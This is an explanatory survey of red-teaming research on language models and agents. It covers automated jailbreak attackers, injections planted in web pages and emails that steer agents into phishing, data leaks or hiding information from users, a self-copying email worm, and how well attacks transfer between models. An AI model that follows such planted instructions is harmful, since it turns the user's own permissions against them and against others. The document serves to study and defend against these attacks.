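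Giving an attacker partial credit for failed attempts can also help. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) introduces an attacker of that name, which the company trained alongside a set of defending models, rewarding each side for beating the other. The technical paper, also titled *GPT-Red* (2026), explains that the reward in the jailbreak exercises was a graded score of how close the reply came to the most harmful possible answer, so two failed attempts could earn different rewards. The researchers had to exclude attacks that already contained the forbidden material and only asked for it in another form, because these would have scored highly without obtaining anything new.

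By the end of training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.6 Sol now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This is a large improvement, but it was measured against the same attacker that supplied the training examples. The attackers trained by Yin and colleagues used indirect injections and succeeded much more often against two other models in the GPT-5.6 family.

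The amount of computation used to train attackers varies widely. OpenAI spent as much on GPT-Red as on some of its largest post-training runs, while Yin's group started from a model with four billion parameters. *Red-TTT* (2026) trains its attacker during the attack on each request. With 120 samples, its average success rate was 72.4%, compared with 55.9% for a Best-of-N baseline.

A trained attacker may also learn one attack and repeat it. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) observed in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that earlier automated methods usually produced attacks that were either varied or successful, but not both. A lack of variety matters more to a developer trying to find every weakness than to a criminal, who needs only one attack that works.

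AI agents can now devise new attack algorithms. In *Claudini* (2026), they did so mostly by recombining ideas from existing methods, and the results outperformed more than 30 of those methods. However, these algorithms need the target's gradients.

### Human testers

Human attackers need no special access and no numerical score. They can read a refusal, guess what caused it and try something unrelated. Automated methods also build on their work. Andriushchenko's group, for example, started from handwritten prompts.

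The main drawback of human testing is that it takes time. OpenAI says human testing exercises are slow to design and run, and can't supply the volume and variety of attacks that training requires. People may also find fewer weaknesses. In OpenAI's own comparison on GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%. Even people's best prompts may not work on other models. In 2023 tests by Chao and colleagues, ten popular handwritten jailbreaks had an average success rate of 56% on Vicuna but 3% on GPT-4.

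### Success rates on three recent models

The old success rates are a poor guide to current models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Nicola Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including privacy, cybersecurity and child safety. The attackers were open models without safety training, and they saw only the text the targets returned.

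Franco used four families of attack. TAP, a tree search, and PAIR revise their prompts in response to the target's replies. The third rewrites a request once, without feedback, to make it more persuasive, and the fourth applies fixed disguises to the text. A scoring model flagged apparent successes during the attacks. Five judge models from five companies then reviewed them, and a jailbreak counted only if at least four judges agreed. The rates are shares of attempts. Tree search and persuasion had one attempt per request, and fixed disguises had six.

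| Confirmed jailbreaks | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative refinement (PAIR), incomplete runs | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The two iterative attack families produced 76% of the confirmed jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 and 92% of those of Fable 5. Fixed disguises had almost stopped working, succeeding 97 times in nearly 94,000 attempts on the two models. Safety training seems to protect much better against these well-known tricks than against an attacker who can read a refusal and rephrase.

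Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5, especially against one-shot persuasion. The attacker may explain some of the gap, because Franco used a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1 and did not rerun the Fable 5 tests with it. But a stronger attacker should raise tree search's success rate on every kind of request, and the rate on child safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. Fable 5.1 is therefore probably less resistant to persuasion than Fable 5, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

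The models also differed in how often they replied. Across tree search and persuasion, Opus 4.8 returned some text in 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5 in 56.1% and Fable 5.1 in 76.4%. Among attempts that drew a reply, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against tree search comes mostly from declining to engage. However, an empty reply still protects the public, and the prompts that each model chose to answer may not have been equally difficult. For persuasion, the gap remained after the same adjustment, with success rates of 3.1% against Opus 4.8, 0.7% against Fable 5 and 9.5% against Fable 5.1.

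The ranking also depends on how strict the judging is. Fable 5 was the most robust of the three under every voting rule, but Opus 4.8 looked weaker than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes were enough to count a reply as harmful. Individual judges called between 20.0% and 66.5% of the flagged replies harmful. No one checked the results by hand on a large scale, and the panel never saw successes that the first scorer had missed.

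Stronger attacks could exceed these rates, because tree search stopped after at most three rounds and Franco tested neither large-scale repeated sampling nor attackers trained by reinforcement learning. About half of the tree search successes against the two Fable models came in the first round, which suggests that more rounds would add few successes. More fresh starts might add many more, as they did for Hughes's group in 2024. But Franco tested the models without the extra filters and monitoring that a company can add, and these safeguards would lower the success rate in practice.

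## How hostile text becomes an agent's action

The models in Franco's tests could fail only by writing something harmful. An attacker who wants a bank transfer needs the agent to make it, not just agree to it.

### From a web page to a tool call

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates workplaces in which researchers can test injections safely. In one of them, a user asks an agent to invite Dora to the company's Slack, a chat service, and mentions that her email address is on her website. The agent calls its web-reading tool, and the software adds the text of the page to the model's context. The page contains the address and an instruction, planted by an outsider, to send a certain link to Alice, a colleague.

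The model now writes its next tool call, which may be the invitation or a message to Alice with the outsider's link in it. In a basic agent, the software runs whichever call the model writes, with the user's permissions, and does not check which text prompted it. If the call is the message, Alice gets a phishing link from someone she works with. The outsider never logged in to anything, and every part of the software worked as its programmers intended.

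Some injections don't need a tool call. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a hotel recommendation when one hotel's listing contains an instruction to always choose that hotel. The harm is in the answer, so restricting the agent's tools would not prevent it.

### What is harder than in a chat, and what is easier

A jailbreak succeeds if the chatbot gives any of many harmful answers, but a hijacked agent has to pick the right tool, fill in the right address or account number, and sometimes make several calls in the right order. The attackers' goals in AgentDojo take between one and twenty steps. If each step independently succeeded 90% of the time, the agent would complete a twenty-step goal only 12% of the time.

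One attacker goal in AgentDojo's travel environment is to make the agent book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. The attack never succeeded against GPT-4o, which often did one of the two but not both. The benchmark counts such a partial success as a failed attack, although the user has lost money or private data. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises four of the five benchmarks it reviews for relying mainly on such pass-or-fail checks.

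In other ways the attacker's job is easier. An agent reads from many places, and an outsider can often write to at least one of them. Greshake and colleagues tried hiding instructions in web pages, emails and the comments of a software package that a code assistant would read, although the injections in comments worked much less well inside larger programs. They also got a mock assistant to save part of the hostile text in its long-term memory. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to look up their last conversation. It then read the saved text and followed the attacker's instructions again.

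Safeguards designed for chat may also miss text from other sources. In 2023, Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed in a jailbreak, but Greshake's group found that it followed such prompts when they came from a web page.

An attacker can leave much of the planning to the model, since the agent's context already supplies the details. In one of Greshake's tests, an injection told Bing Chat to persuade the user to reveal their name but didn't specify a method, and the model came up with its own. Knowing more about the victim helped little in AgentDojo, where a generic injection succeeded against GPT-4o in 45.8% of cases and one that correctly named both the user and the model succeeded in 47.7%.

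### How AgentDojo measures attacks

AgentDojo has four environments: Slack, a travel agency, an online bank, and an office workspace with email, a calendar and file storage. Each has a list of tasks a user might set and a list of goals an attacker might have, and the benchmark tests every combination. In the first version, the workspace had 40 user tasks and 6 attacker goals, which made 240 cases, and the four environments together had 97 user tasks and 629 cases. *SecOPD* (2026) used a later version, which added cases only to the workspace and has 949 in total.

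Debenedetti's group used ordinary code to check the outcome, because an injection that hijacked the agent might also hijack a language model acting as the judge.

The benchmark also records how often the agent completes its user's task, with and without an attack. An attack success rate is hard to interpret without these figures, because an attack may fail only because the agent can't use its tools well enough to carry it out. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest this is why more capable models tended to be easier to attack in the 2024 tests.

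A capable agent can also score well on attack tests because it hesitates to act. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default system prompt. But the records showed that the agent often put off financial actions when the instructions left out details, so the researchers switched to a prompt telling it to act without asking for clarification. An agent that asks before paying is safer, but the lack of successful attacks does not show that the agent recognised them as attacks.

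The result also depends heavily on the environment. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases, possibly because outsiders control much of what the Slack tools return. Most tasks in AgentDojo are short, with an average of three steps according to *AgentDyn* (2026). This limits what the benchmark can show about agents that work for hours through long documents.

### Automated attacks on agents

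Debenedetti's group wrote its injections by hand. Hofer and colleagues tested how well automated attacks developed for chat models work on agents. They adapted GCG, which needs the model's gradients, and TAP, which needs only its responses. They chose five user tasks and four attacker goals from each of AgentDojo's environments, making 80 pairs in total. For each pair they ran the search four times, and they tried each injection six times because an agent may act differently on identical input.

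The targets were two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Google's Gemma3-4B, and OpenAI's GPT-5, which was a frontier model at the time. TAP also used GPT-5 as its attacker.

| Share of attempts that succeeded | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP, single-task | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% |
| GCG, single-task | 23.0% | under 1% |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | under 1% |

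The GCG figures for GPT-5 come from injections made on the open models, because GPT-5's weights are not public. Gemma3-4B resisted GCG better than Qwen3-4B did, but it was also worse at users' tasks, so some of its apparent robustness may be due to lower capability. Hofer's group could not run TAP against Gemma3-4B for technical reasons.

TAP did about twice as well as GCG on Qwen3-4B, with less access to the model and in less time. A single-task search took about 0.6 hours with TAP and 1.5 with GCG, and a universal search took 2.4 hours with TAP and 22 with GCG. Hofer and colleagues argue that the meaning of an injection matters more than its exact tokens. A language model can invent a plausible reason for the agent to act, but GCG changes one token at a time, which makes it hard to find anything similar.

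However, the comparison depends on which model writes TAP's injections. With the smaller GPT-5-mini as the attacker, universal TAP fell from 45.2% to 10.7% on Qwen3-4B, well below GCG, while single-task TAP fell only to 36.6%. Writing one text that works in many situations seems to require a much stronger attacker than writing one for a known situation. A method that looks weak today may also improve simply because its attacker model does.

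The tests also show that an agent can seem willing to obey an attacker but fail to carry out the action correctly. TAP's judge model read the agent's first response and predicted whether the attack would succeed. On Qwen3-4B it caught every real success, but only 52.3% of the successes it predicted were real. The rest were failures of this kind. GCG has a similar weakness because it searches only for text that makes the agent agree to the action.

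TAP attacks succeeded about 5% of the time against GPT-5, but the universal attacks' successes were spread across many pairs, while the single-task attacks worked repeatedly on a few. At least one of the four searches led to a success on 30% of the pairs with universal TAP and on about 14% with single-task TAP.

GPT-5 often responded to an injection by asking for more details, even when the injection told it not to. As with Claude Haiku 4.5, this stopped the attack without showing that the model had recognised it. Injections written as open commands worked well on Qwen3-4B, but GPT-5 mostly ignored them and carried on with the user's task. The few injections that worked on GPT-5 looked like normal content for the document they were in, or made the attacker's action seem necessary for the user's task. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would probably miss these.

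### Injections that work on new tasks and new models

An outsider who plants text on a web page rarely knows what the next visitor will ask an agent to do. To make a universal injection, GCG minimises its average loss over a set of practice cases. TAP has no access to probabilities, so it uses the judge's average score over the same cases. Hofer's group used 18 practice cases from the workspace, banking and Slack environments and excluded the travel environment from the search.

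Against GPT-5, the universal TAP injections did as well on new combinations of tasks within the three practice environments as on the practice cases, but they never succeeded in the unfamiliar travel environment. These injections seem to have depended on the kind of environment but not on the particular task. On Qwen3-4B, universal TAP did almost as well in the travel environment as on the practice cases. Its success rate in the travel environment averaged about 21% over the two models, so its rate on Qwen3-4B must have been about 42%. Universal GCG's success rate dropped more steeply.

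A universal injection does as well as one made for the exact case. Hofer and colleagues suggest that when a search over many cases might otherwise get stuck on a text that only partly works, the other cases push it towards something better.

Injections transferred less readily to new models than to new tasks. Hofer's group tested GCG injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B, unchanged, on seven other models, using 20 task pairs.

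| Share of attempts that succeeded | Single-task GCG | Universal GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source model) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The source model's rates are higher here than in the main test because the researchers kept only injections that had worked on it at least once. Within the Qwen family, the attacks succeeded about a quarter to a third of the time on models up to nearly 60 times larger. They almost never worked on other companies' models, except for a few successes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Differences in design or training probably matter more than size, which can't explain the failures on its own.

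The results cover only one source model and one method. Hofer and colleagues acknowledge that searching over several source models at once might produce injections that transfer better. The test also did not include TAP's readable injections, which may transfer differently from GCG's strings of odd tokens.

### The 2025 public competition

People can also attack agents, and in far greater variety. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a public competition in which almost 2,000 participants attacked agents for a share of $171,800. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. The agents ran on 22 models from eight companies in 44 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had rules for the agent and a specific violation for participants to cause. In one, the agent acted as a medical clerk that was forbidden to reveal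 one patient's records to another. An automated judge scored the attempts, and human experts handled appeals.

Participants submitted about 1.8 million prompts, and just over 62,000 of them (about 3.4%) caused a violation. The paper's main measure is successes divided by user sessions, which averages 12.7%. This figure is higher, presumably because one session can include several prompts.

The paper also reports a 100% success rate, meaning that every model violated its rules at least once in every scenario it faced. The 22 models and 44 scenarios make 968 combinations, each of which received about 1,860 prompts on average. If each prompt had an independent 1 in 400 chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 1,860 tries would still be about 99%.

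So a model can resist nearly every individual prompt and still fail the test. But the 100% figure is meaningful when a single violation does serious damage, as when a company's agent leaks one patient's records despite resisting thousands of other attempts.

The organisers then picked 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them against 19 models. A single attack per scenario caused violations in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, the figure was close to 100% for most models, including two that were not part of the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. Skilled people had already refined these attacks and shown that they worked, so ten of them are far more likely to succeed than ten attempts by a beginner.

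Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, such as improper tool use, where the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because participants chose what to attack and one category of violation had only direct attacks. But indirect injections succeeded more often in all three categories that had both kinds, so the difference in categories can't explain the whole gap.

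The human attacks transferred more readily than Hofer's GCG injections. Attacks that beat the more robust models often beat the weaker ones, and one simple pattern caused violations in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. However, Hofer's group cites a 2026 competition in which 95 attacks that worked on Qwen failed on every closed model. Transfer may be easier from a robust model to a weak one than the other way round.

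More capable models were not reliably safer. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but very different attack success rates, while GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o but not correspondingly more robust. This seems to conflict with AgentDojo, where stronger models were easier to hijack, and with Hofer's tests, where the strongest model was the hardest to hijack. A likely explanation is that greater ability helps an agent carry out any instruction, including the attacker's, while its resistance depends on how its developer trained it. All these models are now old, so little can be inferred about current agents from these attack success rates.

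### Prompts that copy themselves

An agent that sends messages can pass an injection on to other agents. Greshake and colleagues showed this in 2023 with a mock email assistant, which read a hostile message, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the message to them. In *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024), Cohen, Bitton and Nassi studied how far such a prompt could spread. They named their version Morris II, after the 1988 program that copied itself across the early internet.

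A hostile email can spread from one mailbox to another through a common feature of email assistants called retrieval-augmented generation. The software keeps past messages in a searchable store, and when the user wants a draft, it retrieves the most relevant ones and adds them to the model's context. If a hostile message is among them, the model may copy that message's text into the draft, along with private details from the user's other emails. When the user sends the draft, the recipient's assistant stores it, and the process can begin again.

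For the prompt to spread, the software has to retrieve the message, and the model has to copy the hostile text and carry out its instructions. The chance that it spreads is the product of the success rates of these steps. Cohen and colleagues measured this chance with an assistant they built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They tested it on the mailboxes of 20 employees of Enron, an energy company whose emails researchers often use as test data. When the assistant retrieved 20 messages at a time, about one in five of its replies and expanded drafts contained a working copy of the prompt.

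In a separate test of whether the copies survived a long chain, the researchers made sure that the assistant always retrieved the hostile message and passed each output on to the next mailbox. More than 90% of the copies were complete and working up to the eleventh mailbox. By the twentieth, the rate was 40% to 80%, depending on how many other emails were in the context. With ten emails, it was 64% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and close to 100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the losses were even, 64% after 20 steps would mean that about 98% of copies survived each step.

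A worm grows when each infected mailbox infects more than one other on average. With one email in five carrying a copy, it would be enough for each infected mailbox to send an average of just over five emails to new people, provided that those people used similar assistants and nobody noticed the extra text. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), the later conference version, reports that each infected mailbox reached 20 new ones within one to three days.

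These conditions may not hold in practice. The leaked details are visible in the draft, so a user who reads it before sending could stop the spread. The prompt also can't control who receives the email and doesn't send the stolen data back to the attacker, so it is better suited to embarrassing people or spreading spam than to theft. Users couldn't intervene if agents acted without anyone reading their drafts. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports a self-copying attack that spreads between autonomous agents in a production-scale system.

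Cohen's group also proposed a defence, the Virtual Donkey, which relies on the fact that a self-copying prompt has to appear in both the input and the output. It measures how much the draft overlaps with each email in the context, and a small classifier decides whether the overlap is suspicious. If so, the software warns the user before the draft is sent. The defence is fast and takes little compute because it needs no second language model.

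In a test on Enron emails, the Virtual Donkey caught every self-copying prompt and wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary drafts. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on how rare such attacks are. If one draft in 10,000 carried a worm, the user would see about 150 false alarms for each real one and might well start ignoring them. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi report on the project's code page that a later version, DonkeyRail, also caught every worm, with a false alarm rate of 1.7% and a delay of 7.6 to 38.3 milliseconds per draft.

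The Virtual Donkey still worked well when the researchers changed the jailbreak inside the prompt or the harm it was meant to do. It did less well on a different collection of emails, from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State, where it scored between 0.79 and 0.97 at separating worms from ordinary drafts, depending on the measure of overlap (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Cohen's group did not test it against attackers who know how it works, and warns that such attackers might get past it.

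## Which attacks work on other requests and other models

An attacker may want to reuse a working text on a new request, on an agent doing another task, or on another model. Papers often use the same words for all three. Wallace and colleagues called their 2019 triggers transferable across examples and models. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) titled their paper *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, using "universal" for attacks that work on every model, which most later papers would call transfer. Their suffixes often failed on other models, but many worked well on new requests to the same model.

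### New requests to the same model

Meade and colleagues ran GCG on 13 open chat models, using 25 harmful requests from AdvBench in each search. They then tried the suffixes on 25 other AdvBench requests and on four other collections, with subjects such as hate speech, tax fraud and vaccination. On all four models they present in detail, the suffixes did better on the new AdvBench requests than on the ones used in the search. That difference may be chance, since each group had only 25 requests, but there is no sign that the suffixes depended on particular requests. The suffixes also worked on the other four collections, though much less well on one. All the requests were of similar length, so the suffixes might do worse on long ones.

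Attacks of this kind still exist for much newer models. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of testing in April 2026, according to CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington. For Anthropic's Fable 5, the institute found a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Each result concerns a single model, so neither shows that the same text would work on another company's model.

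### The 2023 suffixes on commercial chatbots

The best-known evidence of transfer between models comes from Zou and colleagues. They made two suffixes using Vicuna and one using both Vicuna and Guanaco, then tried all three on commercial models with 388 harmful requests they had not used to find the suffixes.

| Share of requests answered in 2023 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
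|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 31.7% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 36.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% |
| At least one of four strings | 86.6% | 46.9% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 2.1% |

In the last row, the attacker gets four chances per request, one with each suffix and one with a longer string that joins all three. None of the three suffixes alone reached 50% on a commercial model. Replies from PaLM 2, a Google model, varied at random, so the researchers generated eight for each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful. Its 66.0% therefore allows up to 32 replies per request. GPT-4 answered 8.0% of the requests without an attack, so the four strings added about 39 percentage points. The paper's text gives a higher figure for GPT-4 (53.6%) than its table does.

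Fitting a suffix more closely to its source models did not always improve transfer. When Zou's group searched for a suffix using Vicuna and Guanaco, success on other models rose during the first half of the run and then began to fall, while the loss on the source models levelled off. The group took this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the suffix had come to depend on peculiarities of the source models.

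These rates are now out of date. The researchers told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the attack before publication and expected the examples in the paper to stop working.

### The same method on more open models

Meade and colleagues repeated the searches with the source models that had worked best in 2023. They made three suffixes for each combination of sources and tried them on all 13 open models. A safety classifier called Llama Guard judged the replies. They also subtracted the requests that a model answers without any attack:

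gain = max(0, success rate with the suffix − success rate without it)

The average gain was zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B. The developers of these models had used preference training for safety, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The suffixes transferred to some models without such training, including MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but not to OpenChat-3.5-7B, which also lacked it.

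One of their experiments tested whether a model that learns to refuse also learns to resist attack. They trained the untuned version of Llama-2 on replies written by Llama-2-7B-Chat. The copy refused almost as reliably as the original, giving harmful answers to an average of 0.2% of plain requests across five benchmarks. But GCG reached a high success rate against the copy within the first few steps of the search, while the original was much slower and harder to break. A low rate of harmful answers to plain requests is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond to a suffix.

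Preference training can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 was also trained this way, and Meade's group reproduced the transfer to it reported in 2023. The group found little transfer to GPT-4. They drew no firm conclusions from either model because OpenAI might have patched them or added filters.

Some of the failures also came from the search for suffixes. Each search ran for up to 24 hours, but suffixes made directly on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised that model's own success rate by an average of only 4 percentage points. When the researchers attacked both sizes of Llama-2 together, two of the three suffixes drew no harmful answers from either model. A suffix that fails on the model it was made on is a poor test of transfer. Meade and colleagues therefore claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find a transferable suffix for these models, not that none exists.

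Part of the gap between the two groups' results comes from how they counted success. Zou's group reported the better of two suffixes or the combined success of four strings, while Meade's group averaged over three suffixes. If one suffix in three works on 60% of requests and the others never work, the best is 60% and the average is 20%. The best suffix matters most to an attacker who can test several, but the average better shows how reliable the method is. The difference in counting can't explain an average gain of zero, because then none of the three suffixes helped.

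### Images

Image attacks often transfer between classifiers. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether they also transfer between vision-language models, using more than 40 open models. These models have a vision network that processes the picture, a language model that writes the reply, and a connector that passes information from one to the other. The researchers left the harmful requests unchanged and used gradients to find one image that made harmful answers more likely across the whole set of requests. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, scored how harmful and useful the replies were.

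The search succeeded on every model the researchers attacked, in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the model's language component had received safety training. The images worked on many requests, but had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same vision network or the same language model. The researchers then searched for images that worked on eight models at once, and this took about as many steps as attacking one model. These images broke all eight, including on requests left out of the search, but failed on every model outside the group.

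Schaeffer and colleagues next tested nearly identical models to find the point at which transfer begins. An image scored about 87.5% on the model it was made on. On three models that started from the same weights but had extra training data, it scored between 40% and 60%, up from about 15% without the attack. Further training on the same data also weakened the attack. An image made after a model's first pass through its training data scored about 40% on that model after the third pass, close to the roughly 30% measured without an attack. The image did not transfer at all to another model that differed only in that its developers had first trained the connector separately.

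Images made by attacking eight of these near-copies together worked almost as well as possible on a ninth, except when the ninth was the model with the separately trained connector. Few attackers will have eight near-copies of a closed commercial model, but they may have them for a product built on a public model, because other developers often publish their own versions of such models.

As with the suffixes, these failures don't prove that transferable image attacks are impossible. Schaeffer's group lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated searches, which they said might have changed the result. But the images always worked on their source models, so this is clearer evidence of a failure to transfer than the Llama-2 result.

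### The 2026 injection competition

Gray Swan, which helped to run the 2025 competition on agents, later held one devoted to indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents with specialised tools, 15 involved coding agents and 8 involved agents that operate a computer through its screen. About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded.

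In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. The participant controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox and has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave the deadline out of its summary. Most scenarios required both a harmful action and a final reply that hid it. Ordinary code usually checked the action, and a language model scored the reply.

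The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But at least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The organisers left out four scenarios from a pilot round. The number of successes on every model kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants had not run out of working attacks.

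More capable models were only slightly more robust. The correlation between the attack success rate and a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, was −0.31, which could easily be chance with 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on that test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Attacks also succeeded more often on agents with specialised tools (4.8% of attempts) than on those using a computer screen (3.1%) or coding agents (2.5%).

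Some features of the competition made attacks easier than they would be in practice. Participants could read the conversation up to the point of the injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The organisers turned off the separate filters that some companies run, and disabled step-by-step reasoning on most models. Other features made attacks harder. Participants had only one turn, and an action usually didn't count if the agent told its user about it. Participants also chose which attempts to submit for judging, and any they held back counted as failures. Of the 67,634 they submitted, 12.8% succeeded.

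### The transfer matrix

To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, which gave them 2,679. They reran these on all 13 models and on two others that had not been in the competition. Models that can't read images skipped the scenarios that need them. The results form a matrix with a row for each source model and a column for each target. If Aₛ is the set of attacks that originally worked on source s, the entry for target t is

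T(s, t) = number of attacks in Aₛ that work on t ÷ number of attacks in Aₛ

Attacks that had beaten the most robust model also worked on many other models, while those that had beaten weak models mostly worked on other weak ones.

| Source model | Attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 50% or more (rerun on the source) | 44% to 81% |
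| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% | over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on weaker models |

Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, was the weakest target in these reruns, and 53% of all the attacks worked on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the weakest in the competition.

The rerun rate for each target is an average over the rows, weighted by the number of attacks in each. Because 344 attacks came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 from Opus 4.5, the average mostly reflects attacks that had worked on weaker models. Of all 2,679 attacks, 2.5% (about 67) worked on Opus 4.5, and at least 22 of those were among the 44 that came from Opus 4.5. Its rate on attacks from other models was therefore below 2%.

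The 44% to 81% range comes from few attacks. If 44 independent attempts succeed 44% of the time, the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points. The 0% for Qwen's attacks on Opus 4.5 is more precise. No successes in 276 independent attempts would mean the true rate is probably below about 1.1%. Both estimates are less certain than this because many attacks came from the same people and resembled each other.

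An attack could also fail when rerun on the same model it had beaten. Dziemian's group ran each attack only once per target, so some failures on new models must also be due to chance. This probably explains part of the gap between 81% and 100%, and it means the matrix understates what an attacker could do by trying the same text several times.

### Near-identical attacks in many scenarios

The researchers also looked for attacks that worked in several scenarios with only small changes. They converted each successful attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, linked attacks whose lists were very similar, and kept the linked groups that covered at least three scenarios. The largest group had 63 near-identical attacks, which succeeded in 21 scenarios and on 9 models. No other group covered more than 8 scenarios.

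The 63 attacks are good evidence that one idea can work on many tasks, but they don't show that every version worked everywhere. Each attack has a recorded success on only one of the 189 possible pairs of 21 scenarios and 9 models, so the group has recorded successes on at most a third of the pairs. The small changes between versions also matter to an outsider who plants text without knowing the agent's task, and so can't adapt it to the scenario.

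### Who chose the attacks

A single participant wrote all 63. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity in the competition, so the results partly reflect which methods a few dozen people liked and where they applied them. A family could have reached more scenarios if its writer had tried it on more, and other methods may have covered few scenarios because nobody reused them.

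Participants could also reuse attacks that worked. Someone might find an attack on a weak model, try it on five stronger ones and finally get it past Opus 4.5. The attack would then appear in the Opus row, even though the participant had already selected it for working on several models. This inflates the 44–81% range. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They could not remove it by hiding the models' names, because participants could still try the same text on one unnamed model after another.

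Some asymmetry would arise even without this. If attacks differ in strength and models differ in resistance, an attack that beats the strongest model will usually beat weaker ones, while most attacks that beat a weak model will fail against the strongest. Dziemian's group suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. They may be right, but the matrix would look much the same if those attacks were just better versions of ordinary ones.

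Differences in how much attention attackers gave each model are a less likely explanation for the ranking. Most models had between 130 and 160 different attackers, and attacks did not consistently succeed more often on models with more attackers.

Selection also affects the 95 attacks on Qwen that Hofer's group cited as a sign of poor transfer. The organisers published these as a set of attacks that had failed on every closed model. The set leaves out any attack that succeeded on a closed model, so it can't show how often attacks on Qwen fail elsewhere. The success rates of 0% and 1% on the two Claude models are better evidence, because they come from all 276 attacks on Qwen in the rerun.

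### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement about transfer comes from differences in the kind of attack. Many readable injections written by people transferred to other models, whereas images fitted to one model's gradients hardly transferred. GCG's suffixes fell in between, and their results varied greatly by target. Hofer's tests of GCG on agents fit this pattern, since transfer mostly stayed within one model family. The comparison is rough because the image and suffix studies tested whether attacks could obtain forbidden answers, while the competition tested whether they could cause actions.

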